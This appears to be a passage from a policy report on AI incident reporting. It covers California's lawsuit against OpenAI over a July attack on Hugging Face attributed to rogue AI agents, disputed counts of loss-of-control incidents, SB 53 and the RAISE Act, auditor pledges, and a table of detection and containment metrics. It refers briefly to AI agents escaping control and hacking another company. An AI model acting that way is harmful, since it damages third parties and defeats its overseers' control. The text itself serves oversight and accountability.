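On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, arguing that the company had violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had told investigators about more than 80. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had made no more than a third of the incidents public. Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed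 information on dozens of incidents, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that its own investigation had been "extensive and transparent" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has published more about its lapses than SB 53 required. Lawsuits are a slow and irregular source of response data. The complaint gives one interval, for the run of 20 September, but press reports had already given a similar figure.

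The agencies may be able to improve the data without new legislation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a reporting mechanism that "includes" four items, two of which are the date and a short description. That wording arguably sets a minimum, so the agencies could add onset, first signal, recognition and containment to their forms. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs to ensure it receives sufficient information on serious incidents. It also notes that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, so a better Californian form might spread too. The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents (2025) would be another sensible place to define these fields, since it is meant to make reports comparable across countries.

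### Pledges, auditors and published figures

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month both companies, together with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and external auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

The terms of these arrangements will determine whether they produce response times. The agreement for the August investigation at OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response, and an embedded evaluator with the same restriction couldn't measure detection time. The evaluator would need the alert and decision logs, the right to choose which lapses to examine, and permission to publish the response times.

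Auditors generally check whether a company follows its own controls, so they need a stated target to check against. OpenAI has set 30-minute targets for notifying staff and pausing suspicious activity. These are the most specific public commitments on response times among the cases examined here, though they don't cover all of detection or containment.

Such a target can become legally binding. SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and comply with, a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York has a similar rule, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. If OpenAI put its 30-minute targets in its framework, missing one could be a violation even if OpenAI didn't have to report the lapse itself. But this gives companies a reason to keep precise targets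 out of their frameworks.

The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws have asked AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Illinois law already requires third-party safety audits. Verifying the pace of development wouldn't show how quickly a company stops its agents, but the same auditors could check both.

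Some response times are already public for OpenAI's July and September lapses and for the UK AI Security Institute's own. But these incidents were disclosed one at a time. An annual list of every known lapse, with the same types of dates recorded for each, would be far more useful. The authorities could include it in their annual reports without naming any company.

The table shows what an authority could calculate from the information each regime requires. The final column assumes that evaluators or auditors receive the model incident record proposed earlier and its supporting logs, which the pledges might not provide.

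| Metric | EU Code | AI Act, high-risk systems | California and New York | Evaluators or auditors with full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | A range, from the start date and filing date | Only if the logs show onset and recognition | A range, if "the date" means onset | Yes |
| Containment time | No | Only if the logs show recognition and containment | No | Yes |
| Exposure time | In days, if the end date means containment | Often, if the logs cover the whole lapse | No | Yes |
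| Blast radius | Harm and victims, but no standard counts | Partly, from logs | Only what the short description includes | Yes |
| Delay in notifying victims | No | No | No | Yes |
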